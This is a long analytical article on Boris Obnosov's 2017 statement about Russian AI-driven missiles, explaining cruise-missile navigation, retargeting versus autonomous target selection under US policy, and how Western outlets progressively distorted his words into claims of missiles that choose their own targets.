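# Boris Obnosov's 2017 statement on Russian missiles with artificial intelligence

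## What did Obnosov and Bondarev say?

On 20 July 2017, Boris Obnosov, the head of Russia's main manufacturer of air-launched missiles, answered a question about missiles driven by artificial intelligence at an air show near Moscow. In the four sentences quoted by the state news agency TASS, he said that work was under way and would take several more years. By the next day, American outlets were describing Russian weapons that would think for themselves and select their own targets. They had also combined Obnosov's answer with a remark by General Viktor Bondarev, the commander of Russia's Aerospace Forces, about a missile for a future bomber.

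Obnosov, born in 1953, has run the Tactical Missiles Corporation (KTRV, its Russian initials) since 2003, according to Firmas.lv's *OBNOSOV Boris Viktorovich*, a copy of his entry on the British sanctions list. The state-owned group dates from 2002. *Russia Set to Create New Cruise Missiles* (2017), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, put its size at more than 30 enterprises, and Russian Aviation Insider's *Army 2017* (2017) put its 2016 revenue at more than 172 billion rubles. KTRV's plants make most of the precision air-launched missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine, including the long-range Kh-101, according to *Чому санкції не зупинили постачання електроніки для ракет Х-101* (August 2026) in the Ukrainian weekly ZN.ua. Ukraine's Security Service (SSU) suspects Obnosov of helping to wage aggressive war.

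The Kh-101 is a cruise missile, a winged, engine-powered missile that flies through the atmosphere and can steer all the way to its target. Its altitude, its route around a radar, and even its destination can therefore change after launch. A person can set these beforehand or change them by radio during the flight, or onboard software can work some of them out.

The air show was MAKS, held every two years at Zhukovsky. Russian arms makers use it to show their products to buyers and talk to reporters. Vladimir Putin opened the 2017 show two days before Obnosov spoke.

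### The answer at MAKS

TASS's *Russia to develop missiles based on artificial intelligence* (2017) has three paragraphs. The first is TASS's summary, the second is the only one in Obnosov's own words, and the third is an earlier remark by Bondarev that TASS added as background.

TASS did not print the question Obnosov was answering, but described it as being about the development of missiles driven by artificial intelligence. The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in his answer as quoted. Obnosov accepted the topic but called it "this area" and "a very serious field", so readers must infer from his example what he took the field to be.

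Obnosov began with an American example. He said that "we saw this example" in the Americans' use of it in Syria, "when it is possible to re-direct [missiles] to targets." TASS cut something from the middle of that sentence and supplied the word "missiles". He named no weapon in the published quotation. Newsweek guessed, sensibly, that he meant the Tomahawk Block IV, a cruise missile made by the American company Raytheon, in an article that survives as a repost, ictechs' *Russia Is Building a Missile That Makes Its Own Decisions* (2017). Obnosov was describing retargeting in flight, which means sending a missile to a different target after launch, normally on a person's order over a data link. He did not say who or what would do the redirecting in a Russian version.

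He then said that the field required "fundamental research", which is a fairly discouraging thing for the head of a manufacturing group to say. Fundamental research comes before anyone can draw up a specification, so a firm that still needs it doesn't have a product waiting for funds or a test range. His next phrase, "certain successes", is slightly more encouraging but very vague, since he mentioned no test, prototype or missile type. He ended by saying that "we'll still have to work for several years to achieve specific results".

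At the top of its report, TASS wrote that Russia "will roll out artificial intelligence-powered missiles in a few years", and attributed this to Obnosov. This turns "specific results" in a field of research into finished missiles, and several years of further work into a delivery date. Results could have meant a working algorithm or a successful trial, with a weapon another decade off. Obnosov may have said more than TASS quoted, and the summary may rest on the missing part. But a promise of AI missiles within a few years would have been the most newsworthy thing he said that day, and a reporter who had it in Obnosov's own words would surely have quoted them.

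He also said nothing about missiles that choose what to attack. The next day, The Washington Times (2017) attributed a claim about this ability to "Russian defense officials", but the quotation from Obnosov below it doesn't include that claim.

### The missiles he did promise

At the same show that day, Obnosov was more specific about cruise missiles. Asked whether Russia was developing a counterpart to the JASSM, an American air-launched cruise missile for striking well-defended targets from beyond the reach of air defences, he replied that work was under way on a family of missiles with ranges of 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 km, according to TASS's *Russia to develop cruise missiles capable of striking targets at 1,000km range* (2017). He said that "before 2020 we'll surely roll out this family". Russia needed several missiles, he explained, because no single one suits every target and building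 for a longer range than the job needs is sometimes inefficient. By TASS's figures, the basic JASSM reaches 370 km and its extended-range version up to 1,000 km, so the longest-range Russian missile would have matched the range of the extended-range JASSM.

That report does not mention artificial intelligence. In it, Obnosov gave four ranges, a deadline and a reason for the design, none of which he gave in his answer about AI. TASS used the verb "roll out" in its own summary of the AI answer, but Obnosov's quoted use of it was about the JASSM counterpart. It would be a mistake to merge the two answers into a single programme of AI cruise missiles due by 2020.

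The English reports are not a very reliable guide to Obnosov's exact words. Sputnik quoted him on the same programme with ranges of 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 km, which differs from TASS's list, so either one of them got a number wrong or he gave two different lists. Sputnik added that the missiles would be subsonic. The two reports agree on the longest range and on 2020. Both outlets were translating spoken Russian into English quickly, and his answer about AI was translated the same way. The gist of that answer is probably safe, namely that he gave an American example of redirecting missiles and said the research was at an early stage and would take years. The wording is not reliable enough to support an argument that depends on the difference between "a few" and "several".

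### Bondarev's missile for the PAK DA

In August 2012, as commander-in-chief of the Air Force, Bondarev predicted that the next generation of fighters and bombers would mostly fly without crews, according to Interfax's *Next generation of military aircraft will be unmanned* (2012). He repeated the forecast for planes and helicopters in August 2017, in Sputnik's *Next-Generation Russian Air Force Aircraft to Be Unmanned* (2017). By November of that year he had left the command and chaired the defence committee of the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. In that role he said that AI would be able to replace a pilot in the cockpit, and he imagined one operator on the ground running a whole unmanned squadron, according to Russian Aviation's *Artificial intelligence will be able to replace pilot in an aircraft cockpit* (2017). His statements about AI are best read as a customer's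 forecasts, because he had commanded the service that would fly such weapons but didn't build them.

Bondarev's remark, which became attached to Obnosov's, was about the PAK DA, a stealth bomber that the Tupolev design bureau had been developing since 2009 to replace Russia's three types of long-range bomber. He said it would be slow because a missile-carrying bomber could not be both supersonic and invisible to radar, and the designers had put stealth first. He said the aircraft would carry AI-guided missiles with a range of up to 7,000 km. Each missile could analyse the air and radar situation and "determine its direction, altitude and speed". He added, "We're already working on such missiles."

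He described route adaptation, in which the missile changes its own altitude, speed or direction in flight, for example to stay clear of a radar, but keeps its assigned target. He listed no other changes.

Newsweek dated the remark to February 2017 and credited it to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, "in comments translated and analyzed by The Aviationist". The month is right, but The Aviationist was passing on an existing translation, most likely Sputnik's. The Aviationist's *Russia to start building its next generation flying wing stealth bomber* (2017) appeared on 27 February and cited Sputnik for its news about the bomber. The same quotation had already run in identical English on the evening of 24 February, in Russian Aviation's *Russia's Next-Gen Stealth Bomber* (2017). It also appears in Sputnik's *Russia's future stealth bomber would replace Tu-22, Tu-95 and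 Tu-160 planes* (2017), which the website Space Daily republished on 28 February. All three articles misspell "Rossiyskaya" as "Rossiskaya".

None of the three gives a day or a place for the remark. Russian Aviation and Sputnik both led with remarks by Evgeniy Fedorov, the scientific director of a state aviation institute, and put Bondarev's words at the end as supporting material. Bondarev spoke no later than 24 February and may well have spoken earlier, since part of his message was old by then. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Russia's PAK DA bomber* reports that he had said in August 2013 that the bomber would be subsonic.

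It is not known where Obnosov made the remark, though two later articles name an occasion. Warrior Maven's bomber story, *Russia’s aircraft industry is forging ahead with the construction of its next-generation*, says he spoke at "a 2017 press conference" but gives no date or city. This could be true, but nothing in the February articles supports it. *Russia unveils terrifying new AI 'superweapon'* (Siedel, 2019) says he was addressing a gathering at MAKS. The remark cannot have originated there, because it had been in print for five months when the show opened.

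In July, TASS called Bondarev the "then" commander-in-chief of the Air Force and reported that he had spoken "earlier". But he was still in command on 12 August, when Sputnik quoted him on unmanned aircraft. TASS may have been referring to something he said under his old title, before the Air Force became part of the new Aerospace Forces in 2015, or its English desk may have made a mistake. TASS's paraphrase also differs a little from the February quotation. It describes cruise missiles "with elements of artificial intelligence" for Russian combat aircraft in general and doesn't mention the PAK DA. Bondarev may have made the point more than once. If TASS was paraphrasing an older remark, the gap between the two men's remarks is longer.

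Bondarev was therefore not following up on Obnosov, and there is little sign that Obnosov was following up on Bondarev. Bondarev described a missile that works out its own route, while Obnosov was talking about sending missiles to new targets, with an American precedent in mind. Bondarev's missile also cannot belong to the family that Obnosov promised before 2020, because its range is seven times that of the longest-range missile in that family. The two remarks appear together because a TASS editor reasonably put them in the same short report.

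### The 2050 estimate

On 11 August, three weeks after MAKS, the newspaper Izvestia published an interview in which Obnosov gave a very different date. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group, posted a two-sentence digest of Sputnik's *Russia Could Build Cruise Missiles With Self-Learning Ability by 2050* (2017). By that account, cruise missiles able "to choose their tactic and trajectory when pursuing a target" could be available as early as 2050. Russian engineers would need thirty years to put artificial intelligence into missiles, even "if we made more effort".

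The digest presents only those last five words as Obnosov's own. The year appears to be rounded, since three decades from 2017 is 2047. The condition implies that the wait would be even longer at the current level of effort.

Obnosov appears to have contradicted himself. Speaking about AI in missiles, he gave a timeline of several years in July and thirty years in August. If TASS's summary is accurate, the two statements conflict, because missiles that Russia will roll out in a few years can't also be three decades away.

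His quoted words are easier to reconcile. His July example was redirecting a missile to another target, which he believed the Americans had already done in Syria, and a manufacturer could reasonably hope to match an existing capability within several years. The August missile is more ambitious. It picks a tactic as well as a path while it closes on its target, and Sputnik called it self-learning in its headline. He could therefore have held both estimates at once. He could even have been thinking of a single long programme, with the first "specific results" after several years and the finished weapon around the middle of the century, which would fit his remark about fundamental research quite well.

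The second reading seems better, though not by much. In July he answered a question about AI missiles without distinguishing retargeting from anything more advanced. The August evidence is also mostly Sputnik's paraphrase. Izvestia's Russian text could change this assessment if it showed whether he treated retargeting as a separate, nearer goal. Under either reading, the missile has a target to pursue, and he does not say in the digest that it would find one itself.

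Obnosov's August estimate is harder to reconcile with Bondarev's statement. Bondarev had said the PAK DA's missiles would do something close to choosing a trajectory, and in February 2017 the first deliveries of that bomber were due to begin in 2023. Obnosov's date was more than a quarter of a century later. Some of the gap may come from the word "tactic", which covers more than altitude, speed and direction, and "already working on" a missile gives no date for finishing it. But where the two do conflict, Obnosov's estimate deserves more weight, since he ran the group that makes Russia's air-launched cruise missiles and had commercial reasons to name an earlier date.

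## Does redirecting a missile in flight mean that it chooses its target?

No, redirecting a missile means changing its destination after launch, and with the American missile that Obnosov probably had in mind, a person picks the new destination. A modern cruise missile does a great deal by itself in flight, including comparing camera images with stored pictures, so the confusion is understandable, but most of that automation only works out where the missile is.

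### How a cruise missile finds its way

An older US Air Force intelligence report, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, divides the flight into three phases. At launch, the missile steers by inertial navigation alone. In midcourse, it corrects its inertial position with satellite signals, terrain or images of the ground. In the target area, it uses either more accurate terrain data or a seeker, the sensor in its nose that finds and tracks the target.

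An inertial system measures the missile's acceleration and rotation and adds up these measurements over time to calculate its position, speed and orientation from a known starting point, without any outside signal. The measurement errors also add up. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration causes a position error of about ½*at*² after a time *t*, so an error of 0.001 m/s² grows to roughly 180 m in ten minutes. *Guidance and Navigation in the Global Engagement Department* (Riedel, Hall and colleagues, 2010) explains that all navigation systems drift like this and need updates. Riedel and Hall's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University helped develop the methods that the Tomahawk uses to correct its position.

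Satellite navigation is the simplest correction. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives its accuracy as about ten metres. That is accurate enough for many fixed targets, but an enemy can jam the signal, so the Tomahawk Block IV also keeps two older methods.

One of these systems uses a radar altimeter to measure the rise and fall of the ground below, and software looks for the stretch of a stored height map that fits best. This works better over rough ground, because different stretches of a plain have similar profiles. The system compares position fixes from different maps and accepts a correction only if two of them agree.

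The other method matches pictures. Planners choose a patch of ground along the route and load a processed reconnaissance image of it into the missile. As the missile passes over, a camera photographs the ground. Software reduces each photograph to black and white points, tries it at every possible position on the stored image, and counts the points that agree. If black and white were equally common, a photograph of 10,000 points would match at about 5,000 by chance when laid over the wrong ground, so the right position has to score well above that. Shadows, seasonal changes and new buildings lower the score.

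Picture matching corrects the missile's position, although it is the step that looks most like a search for a target. People choose in advance which patch of ground to match, and it need not be the target. Riedel and colleagues note that if the target is stationary and its location is known, guidance then computes a path to it, such as the Tomahawk's final dive. The missile can therefore hit a building without recognising it as one.

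### Who or what sets the destination

In everything described so far, someone supplies the target as an input, and the software calculates how to reach it. The three abilities that the news stories conflated differ in what happens to that input after launch.

| Ability | What can change | Who or what decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route adaptation | Altitude, speed or direction | Onboard software | In flight, when it detects a threat such as a radar |
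| Retargeting in flight | The assigned target | Normally a person, over a data link | In flight, when the order arrives |
| Autonomous target selection | The object the missile attacks | Onboard software, using criteria that people wrote | When a sensor finds something that fits |

A missile that adapts its route in flight still heads for the target a person chose. Suppose a missile is 300 km from its target and detects a radar with a range of 40 km halfway along the straight path. Bending the path 45 km to one side at the halfway point keeps the missile out of range and adds about 13 km to the trip. Software can weigh the extra fuel against the danger and decide to take the detour. This would be useful for the missile Bondarev described, because a 7,000 km flight at an airliner's speed takes about eight hours, and the enemy may move its radars in that time.

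With autonomous target selection, software rather than a person selects the particular object that the missile hits. People still have some control over the result because they write the criteria and choose the area.

### The Tomahawk Block IV

Newsweek took Obnosov's American example to be the Tomahawk Block IV, which entered the US fleet in 2004. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page from the US Navy command that buys the missile, describes a two-way satellite link through which the Navy can reprogram it in flight. The Navy can redirect it to any of 15 alternate targets stored before launch, or to any other GPS coordinates someone supplies. The missile can also loiter over an area, and its camera can send back pictures of damage.

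NAVAIR says the missile loiters "in order to respond to emerging targets", which could suggest that it spots them itself. But the Navy officer who ran the programme said that operators reprogram the missile and commanders can switch it from one target to another, according to Garamone (2004) in *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, a Pentagon news story. In Defense Update's trade-press article *Tomahawk Block IV Tactical Cruise Missile (TLAM)*, a "strike controller" redirects the missile. RTX, the manufacturer, says in *Modern, mature, powerful* that the missile changes course "instantly on command".

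IBTimes UK's *Russia developing AI-powered cruise missile that can think, steer, and select targets* cited the same manufacturer for a missile that can circle for hours and "shift course instantly", but did not mention a command. Without that detail, a reader could easily think the missile decides for itself.

It is also unclear whether the Americans redirected any missiles in Syria. Obnosov gave no date, but he probably meant the strike of 7 April 2017, three months before MAKS, when two US destroyers fired 59 Tomahawks at the Shayrat air base. IBTimes UK reported that the United States had used the Block IV in Syria, but for retargeting it relied on the manufacturer's list of the missile's abilities. It gave no instance of a missile changing target there, and NAVAIR's description doesn't mention Syria.

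The strike also offered little reason to redirect missiles in flight, since hangars and fuel tanks don't move and planners could assign every aim point before launch. Operators might still have redirected a missile, for instance to hit the target of one that failed, but neither account is evidence that they did. Obnosov's own words, "when it is possible to re-direct", could equally mean that the missiles had this ability or that operators used it that night. His example is therefore good evidence of what he had in mind, but it doesn't do much to establish what happened at Shayrat.

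### When the target is already gone

Suppose a missile is twenty minutes from a coastal radar station when another missile destroys the station. If the first missile can adapt only its route, it may avoid the remaining defences, but it will then hit the destroyed station.

If operators can retarget the missile, it may still be useful, but someone first has to learn that the station has been destroyed. An earlier Block IV with a working camera might send a picture. An officer then selects one of the stored alternate targets or sends new coordinates, and the missile turns. If jamming blocks the order, the missile continues to the destroyed station unless planners gave it other instructions beforehand.

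For example, the missile could be instructed to fly to the fourth stored alternate if its camera shows that the first target is in ruins. The software would then switch targets without an outside order. This is more automatic than anything in the published descriptions of the Block IV, but it isn't autonomous target selection, because a person picked both targets.

A missile that selected its own target would search the area for anything that fitted a description, such as a radar transmitting in a certain way. It might find and attack a mobile radar that its own side had not located, but it might also attack a decoy or a civilian radar that met the criteria. This ability is both useful and dangerous because the missile can attack an object that no person has examined and approved as a target.

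*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis, presents a harder, hypothetical case. A swarm of drones is sent against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. A person chose the formation, but it is unclear whether that choice still covers a lone tank that the software classifies as a former part of it.

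### The American test

The US government's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the weapon can select its own targets. Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from a person. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and could stop it, as long as it doesn't need the operator's approval to attack.

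A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The group must be a particular one, such as a certain flotilla, and not a type of target, such as any tank of a given model. Within that limit, the weapon can also track and identify potential targets and home in on the selected one.

By this test, a Block IV that flies to coordinates sent by an operator is semi-autonomous. This is true even if the missile plans its whole path, as long as it attacks only what an operator chose. Many homing missiles are also semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, gives the Javelin and the Stinger as examples of fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after launch but don't qualify as autonomous. The Department of Defense classifies homing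 weapons that lock on only after launch partly by how people use them. They count as semi-autonomous only if operators fire them so that the seeker, when it switches on, will probably find only the targets the operators selected.

This is an American policy test, and other countries need not accept it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American wording may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. But the test suits this case, because Western outlets claimed specifically that Russia's missiles would select targets.

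### Selecting targets without modern AI

The American definition doesn't mention artificial intelligence. The directive has separate requirements for weapons that incorporate AI, which would make little sense if every autonomous weapon did so. Autonomy and AI are easy to confuse because recognising a tank in a photograph is hard and modern machine learning is good at it, but many targets are easier to recognise than a tank.

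A working radar broadcasts its own position, and the Israeli Harpy can loiter for hours, searching for radar emissions to attack. CSIS dates the Harpy to the late 1980s and calls it an autonomous weapon. Just Security dates it to the early 1990s and says it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of one. Either way, the Harpy is decades older than the neural networks people now call AI.

Anti-ship missiles raised the same problem early, because ships move. A missile that flies 450 km at 900 km/h is in the air for half an hour, in which time a ship moving at 30 knots can travel about 28 km in any direction. The usual solution, according to the National Academies, is to guide the missile to a point where its own sensor can be expected to find the target. If the sensor finds several ships, the software needs a rule for picking one, which can be as crude as taking the strongest radar echo or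 the ship nearest the predicted position.

The Soviet P-700 Granit, a very large anti-ship missile that entered service in the early 1980s, has the most impressive reputation of this kind. In the popular account, one missile in a salvo climbs to search with its radar and sends what it finds to the others, which stay low. If the defenders shoot it down, another climbs to replace it. The missiles also divide the enemy ships among themselves by importance. A radar seeker with programmed rules was unremarkable for the period, but the coordination between missiles is less certain. The claims about it rest largely on Soviet and Russian descriptions of a secret system, and no navy has ever fired a salvo of Granits at an enemy fleet. If the account is true, Soviet engineers had missiles dividing targets by fixed rules more than thirty years before Obnosov spoke of fundamental research.

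Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is a newer American case. According to public descriptions, it can steer around defences it detects on the way and then find a particular ship within a group, even without a data link. But if operators have assigned that ship, or the specific group it belongs to, the missile is still semi-autonomous under the American test. The Harpy has a better claim to be autonomous, although its recognition is much simpler.

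### What Obnosov and Bondarev were describing

Bondarev's remark is the easier one to classify, since everything he listed is route adaptation.

Obnosov's example was retargeting in flight, but his comment about research doesn't fit it very well. The Americans had fielded the Block IV thirteen years earlier, and building a satellite link with a list of stored targets is engineering work, so it would be odd to say that copying it required fundamental research. He may have meant a more ambitious missile, with onboard software doing some of the redirecting. Or he may have been talking about AI in general, as the question did, and used Syria as a familiar example. The second explanation seems more likely because the published answer doesn't mention a missile finding or choosing a target. But the answer is only four sentences long, so the first can't be ruled out.

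## How did the story become one about missiles that choose their own targets?

Journalists built the claim in stages, mostly by rewriting one another's articles. On 20 July 2017 Newsweek put Obnosov's answer in the same article as a passage about weapons that pick their own targets. The next day The Washington Times stated that Russia was developing such weapons, and other outlets soon did the same. None of them had a new quotation from Obnosov or anyone else at KTRV.

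### Other Russian AI weapons that month

Reporters had some reason to expect a story of this kind. On 5 July the Kalashnikov Group, which makes the AK-47 rifle, announced an automated gun that it called a "combat module". According to TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017), neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, enabled the gun "to identify targets and make decisions". So two weeks before MAKS, a Russian arms company was advertising something close to autonomous target selection, though for a gun rather than a missile.

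The electronics group KRET showed research software at MAKS. In TASS's *Russian radio-electronic company working on artificial brain components for drones* (2017), a week after Obnosov's answer, KRET adviser Vladimir Mikheyev described a future drone that would decide entirely on its own how to carry out its task. He said that in simulations the drones sometimes had trouble identifying targets or refused to carry out combat missions.

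Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* (2017) also gave reasons for caution. It cited an analyst, Sergey Denisentsev, who had said that Russian firms needed new markets such as robots and that selling them would take "strong promotional effort". The article mentioned a 2016 Sputnik report that Syrian forces had killed 70 fighters with the help of Russian combat robots. Aric Toler of the investigative group Bellingcat had traced that report to a fake blog post.

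Vice's *How Worried Should You Be About the AK-47 Company’s New Killer Robots?* (2017) asked outside experts about Kalashnikov's gun. The roboticist Patrick Lin asked what exactly the network was learning to do, since recognising a person is much easier than recognising an armed enemy. Peter W. Singer, who has written a book on military robots, pointed out that the meaning of "AI" is fluid, "let alone across languages". Both points apply to Obnosov's answer. Vice and Defense One also asked Kalashnikov for comment but got none. None of the reporters who wrote about Obnosov's missile mentioned asking KTRV what he had meant.

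TASS is also partly to blame. Its headline, "Russia to develop missiles based on artificial intelligence", was mild enough, but its opening line overstated Obnosov's answer. A foreign reporter who repeated that line was trusting Russia's state news agency to summarise a Russian official correctly. However, TASS wrote nothing about missiles choosing targets.

### Newsweek's additions and its cut

Newsweek's article, which ictechs reposted, opened by describing missiles and drones that would use artificial intelligence "to think for itself", a claim it attributed to "weapons manufacturers and defense officials". It also reported that Obnosov told his audience he had studied the Tomahawk Block IV and wanted to copy features such as switching targets in flight. Newsweek presented its own guess about the missile as something Obnosov had said.

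Newsweek also shortened the quotation, which probably did more damage than anything it added. It began quoting Obnosov at "Work in this area is under way" and left out the sentence before, in which he talked about redirecting missiles. In TASS's version, "this area" refers back to that sentence, but without it the phrase refers to whatever the writer puts before the quotation. Newsweek put its own account of retargeting there, so the meaning stayed about right, but writers who reused the shortened quotation put other things there.

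Further down, Newsweek called giving a weapon the power to choose its targets a "more recent and controversial innovation" and gave Chinese and American examples. It then returned to Russia, reporting that Bondarev had discussed "such smart missiles" for the PAK DA, which it called a fighter. Many readers would take "such" to mean missiles that choose their targets, although Newsweek never wrote that the Russian missile would do this, and the quotation from Bondarev that followed covered only direction, altitude and speed.

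It credited The Aviationist with analysing Bondarev's comments but left out the analysis, which was sceptical. The Aviationist had called the bomber's schedule "rather optimistic" and warned that the claims about Russia's new aircraft and their weapons would "have to be backed by facts".

### The claim becomes explicit

The Washington Times opened its 21 July article by reporting that Russian weapons would use AI "to select targets and outmaneuver defensive systems", according to "Russian defense officials". It took its quotations of Obnosov and Bondarev from Newsweek, and the attribution to officials seems to come from there too. But Newsweek had attributed to officials and manufacturers the much vaguer claim that the weapons would think.

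The claim about outmanoeuvring defences is a fair reading of what Bondarev said. The article's closest support for the claim about selecting targets is a remark by Armen Isaakyan, the head of the drone maker Kronstadt, about groups of drones that carry out missions autonomously, "sharing tasks between them". The Washington Times wrote of "weapons", which could include drones, so perhaps its reporter had Isaakyan's remark in mind. But he was a company head talking about drones, which can share tasks without choosing their targets.

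The newspaper did not mention Syria, the Tomahawk or redirection. It also left out Bondarev's first name and rank, and the month of his remark, so readers could not tell that the remark was five months old.

Futurism's *Russia Is Building an AI-Powered Missile That Can Think for Itself* (2017) went further. Like Newsweek, it distinguished weapons that act on sensor data from weapons that choose their own targets. It then wrote, "Creating such weapons is now Russia's goal", immediately followed by Obnosov's "Work in this area is under way". The quotation is accurate, but its placement makes Obnosov appear to confirm a goal he hadn't mentioned. Futurism also reported that Russia hoped to match the Block IV. By its own account, though, the most advanced weapons at the time typically couldn't choose their targets, so matching one wouldn't give Russia a missile that could.

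Globalo (2017) published a close rewrite of Futurism's article that even repeats its misspelling of TASS as "TAAS". Futurism had warned of a "dangerous new level" of warfare, and Globalo called the level "frighteningly dangerous".

A comma in the quotation is some further evidence of copying. TASS printed "certain successes are available but we'll still have to work", and Newsweek, The Washington Times, Futurism and Globalo all add a comma before "but". Any editor might do that, so it proves little by itself, but all four also begin the quotation at the same place. They should therefore count as a single reading of TASS, by Newsweek, not as four independent reports.

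### The Next Web and International Business Times

Two other outlets printed the sentence about redirecting missiles but drew opposite conclusions from it. The Next Web's *Russia is developing AI missiles to dominate the new arms race* (2017), published on 27 July, gave one of the most careful readings of the statement, despite having one of the most alarming headlines. It argued that Obnosov was probably describing ordinary Tomahawks, which "can't choose their own targets", and that redirecting a missile takes only good programming and some human involvement. It mentioned target selection as something people fear when an arms maker talks about AI.

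The Next Web also made mistakes. It removed TASS's square brackets around "missiles", which made an editor's word look like Obnosov's. It also concluded that Russia was working to weaponise AI's ability to learn, although Obnosov had said nothing about learning. The text of its article was still more informative than any of the others, but the headline referred to a Russian bid for dominance that the text doesn't describe.

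IBTimes UK wrote, without attribution, "The aim is to create a missile that can choose its own targets." Its article had appeared by 7 August, when the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group, posted a digest titled *Russia developing AI-powered missile that can think, steer, and select targets* (2017).

IBTimes UK did not name Bondarev. It presented the abilities he had listed as the "specific results" that Obnosov expected after several years. This made the article inconsistent, because the results it listed were altitude, direction and speed, with no mention of targets. In a smaller change, Obnosov's "certain successes are available" became "certain aspects of such systems are available", which suggests that parts of the missile already existed.

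By late August the same outlet had dropped the conditional language. International Business Times' *Russian army expo 2017* (2017) was about the Yermak, a planned air-defence system that its designers expected to enter service by 2030. Between two paragraphs about the system, the article credits Russia with "advances" on AI-powered cruise missiles "that can choose their own targets", in a single sentence with no source and no connection to the surrounding text. That sentence may have been a link to the earlier article that ended up in the text. If so, the outlet's only evidence for the "advances" was its own rewriting of Obnosov's answer.

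### Policy papers in 2018

Policy writers were more careful about targets but less careful about dates. Bendett (2018), in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, wrote that KTRV "has said" Russia would roll out AI-powered missiles in a few years, which repeats TASS's opening line almost word for word but omits Obnosov's caveat about fundamental research. Bendett saw no reason for immediate alarm about such weapons, kept Bondarev's remark separate, and did not add targets to it.

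*The Future of Destruction* (Nichols, 2018), a paper from a US Defense Department information centre, listed the missiles proposed for the PAK DA as an example of AI controlling a weapon, which Nichols said had been happening "for decades". Nichols kept the word "proposed", but listed the missiles with the P-800 Oniks, a Russian anti-ship missile already in service, and did not otherwise indicate that they were any less real. Nichols cited The Washington Times, which had quoted Newsweek, which had quoted The Aviationist, which had quoted Rossiyskaya Gazeta, probably through Sputnik.

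### The "superweapon" of 2019

In July 2019 the Australian site news.com.au reported the two remarks as current news. The New Zealand radio station Newstalk ZB republished the article on 14 July under the headline "Russia unveils terrifying new AI 'superweapon'", although Russia had unveiled no such weapon. The article mentions "MAKS-2017", from which a reader could work out the date, but it begins by reporting that Bondarev "has told" the air show that his aircraft "would soon be getting" the missiles. It also calls him commander-in-chief, a post he had left by November 2017.

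Siedel, the article's author, also reversed the order of the two men's statements. In the article, Bondarev makes the announcement at MAKS, and Obnosov is "adding" to it.

According to Siedel, Bondarev said the missiles would make decisions about "altitude, speed, course — and targets". TASS's paraphrase includes the first three, but targets appear in neither that paraphrase nor the February quotation. Adding them turns route adaptation into autonomous target selection. The 2017 versions had attributed target selection to unnamed officials or to nobody. Siedel attributed it to a named general, so this version is the most likely to mislead someone looking for a source.

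Siedel also changed Obnosov's Syrian example. In the 2019 article, Obnosov tells TASS that American missiles could "redirect themselves" after "realising" that their original target had already been destroyed. In the quotation TASS published, he doesn't mention missiles realising anything. TASS cut part of that sentence, so he may have mentioned destroyed targets, but even that would not show that the missiles redirected themselves.

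Siedel acknowledged that neither man had said which missiles he meant, and suggested two "apparent contenders" that Putin had presented in 2018: the Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, and the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. But Bondarev was talking about cruise missiles for aircraft, while the Avangard is launched on an intercontinental ballistic missile and the Burevestnik from the ground. The guess has some basis, though, because the Avangard's developer belongs to KTRV.

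The rest of the article casts doubt on its headline. Siedel wrote of two weapons, the Avangard and the Burevestnik, "But first, they have to fly." He reported that Russia could not make the heat-resistant parts the Avangard needed and that a failed Burevestnik launch had left nuclear debris in the Barents Sea.

### What happened to "several years"

Most outlets kept Obnosov's caveat about timing, but it didn't correct the story because "several years" refers only to when a weapon might arrive, not what it would do. When a writer changed the subject of the quotation to missiles that choose their own targets, the caveat became a forecast for those missiles.

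| Article | Redirecting missiles | "Fundamental research" | "Several years" | Russian weapons choose targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsweek, via ictechs | Paraphrased | Quoted | Quoted | Suggested by context |
| The Washington Times | Dropped | Quoted | Quoted | Stated |
| Futurism | Dropped | Quoted | Quoted | Stated as a goal |
| Globalo | Dropped | Quoted | Quoted | Stated as a possibility |
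| The Next Web | Quoted | Quoted | Quoted | Raised as a fear |
| IBTimes UK | Quoted | Quoted | Paraphrased | Stated as the aim |
| International Business Times, August | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Stated, with "advances" |
| Bendett | Dropped | Dropped | "A few years" | Not stated |
| Siedel | Altered | Dropped | Quoted, two years late | Stated |

Obnosov's August estimate of 2050 could have corrected the timing, but it got far less attention. Sputnik put the year in its headline, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance shared that report four days after it summarized the IBTimes UK article. Newsweek, The Washington Times and Futurism do not seem to have followed up on the estimate. International Business Times published its sentence about "advances" roughly two weeks after the estimate.

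### The encyclopedia version

Wikipedia's article on the AI arms race still includes a version of the claim. According to the article, Bondarev said that by February 2017 Russia was already developing AI-guided missiles that "could decide to switch targets mid-flight".

Bondarev did speak of AI-guided missiles in February. But "switch targets mid-flight" is Newsweek's phrase for what Obnosov supposedly admired in the Tomahawk, and neither man is on record as saying that a missile would "decide" to do it. The claim is milder than the 2017 headlines, since a missile could switch between two targets that people had chosen beforehand, but it is still wrong about Bondarev, who spoke only of how the missile would fly.

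## Was such a missile shown in 2017, and has Russia fielded one since?

KTRV doesn't seem to have shown an AI missile at MAKS in 2017, and its later cruise missiles have fairly ordinary guidance. The Russian missile closest to what the headlines described is the S-71M, which another company makes. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported that one of these missiles contained a computer suited to running AI, but nobody has shown publicly what the computer does in flight.

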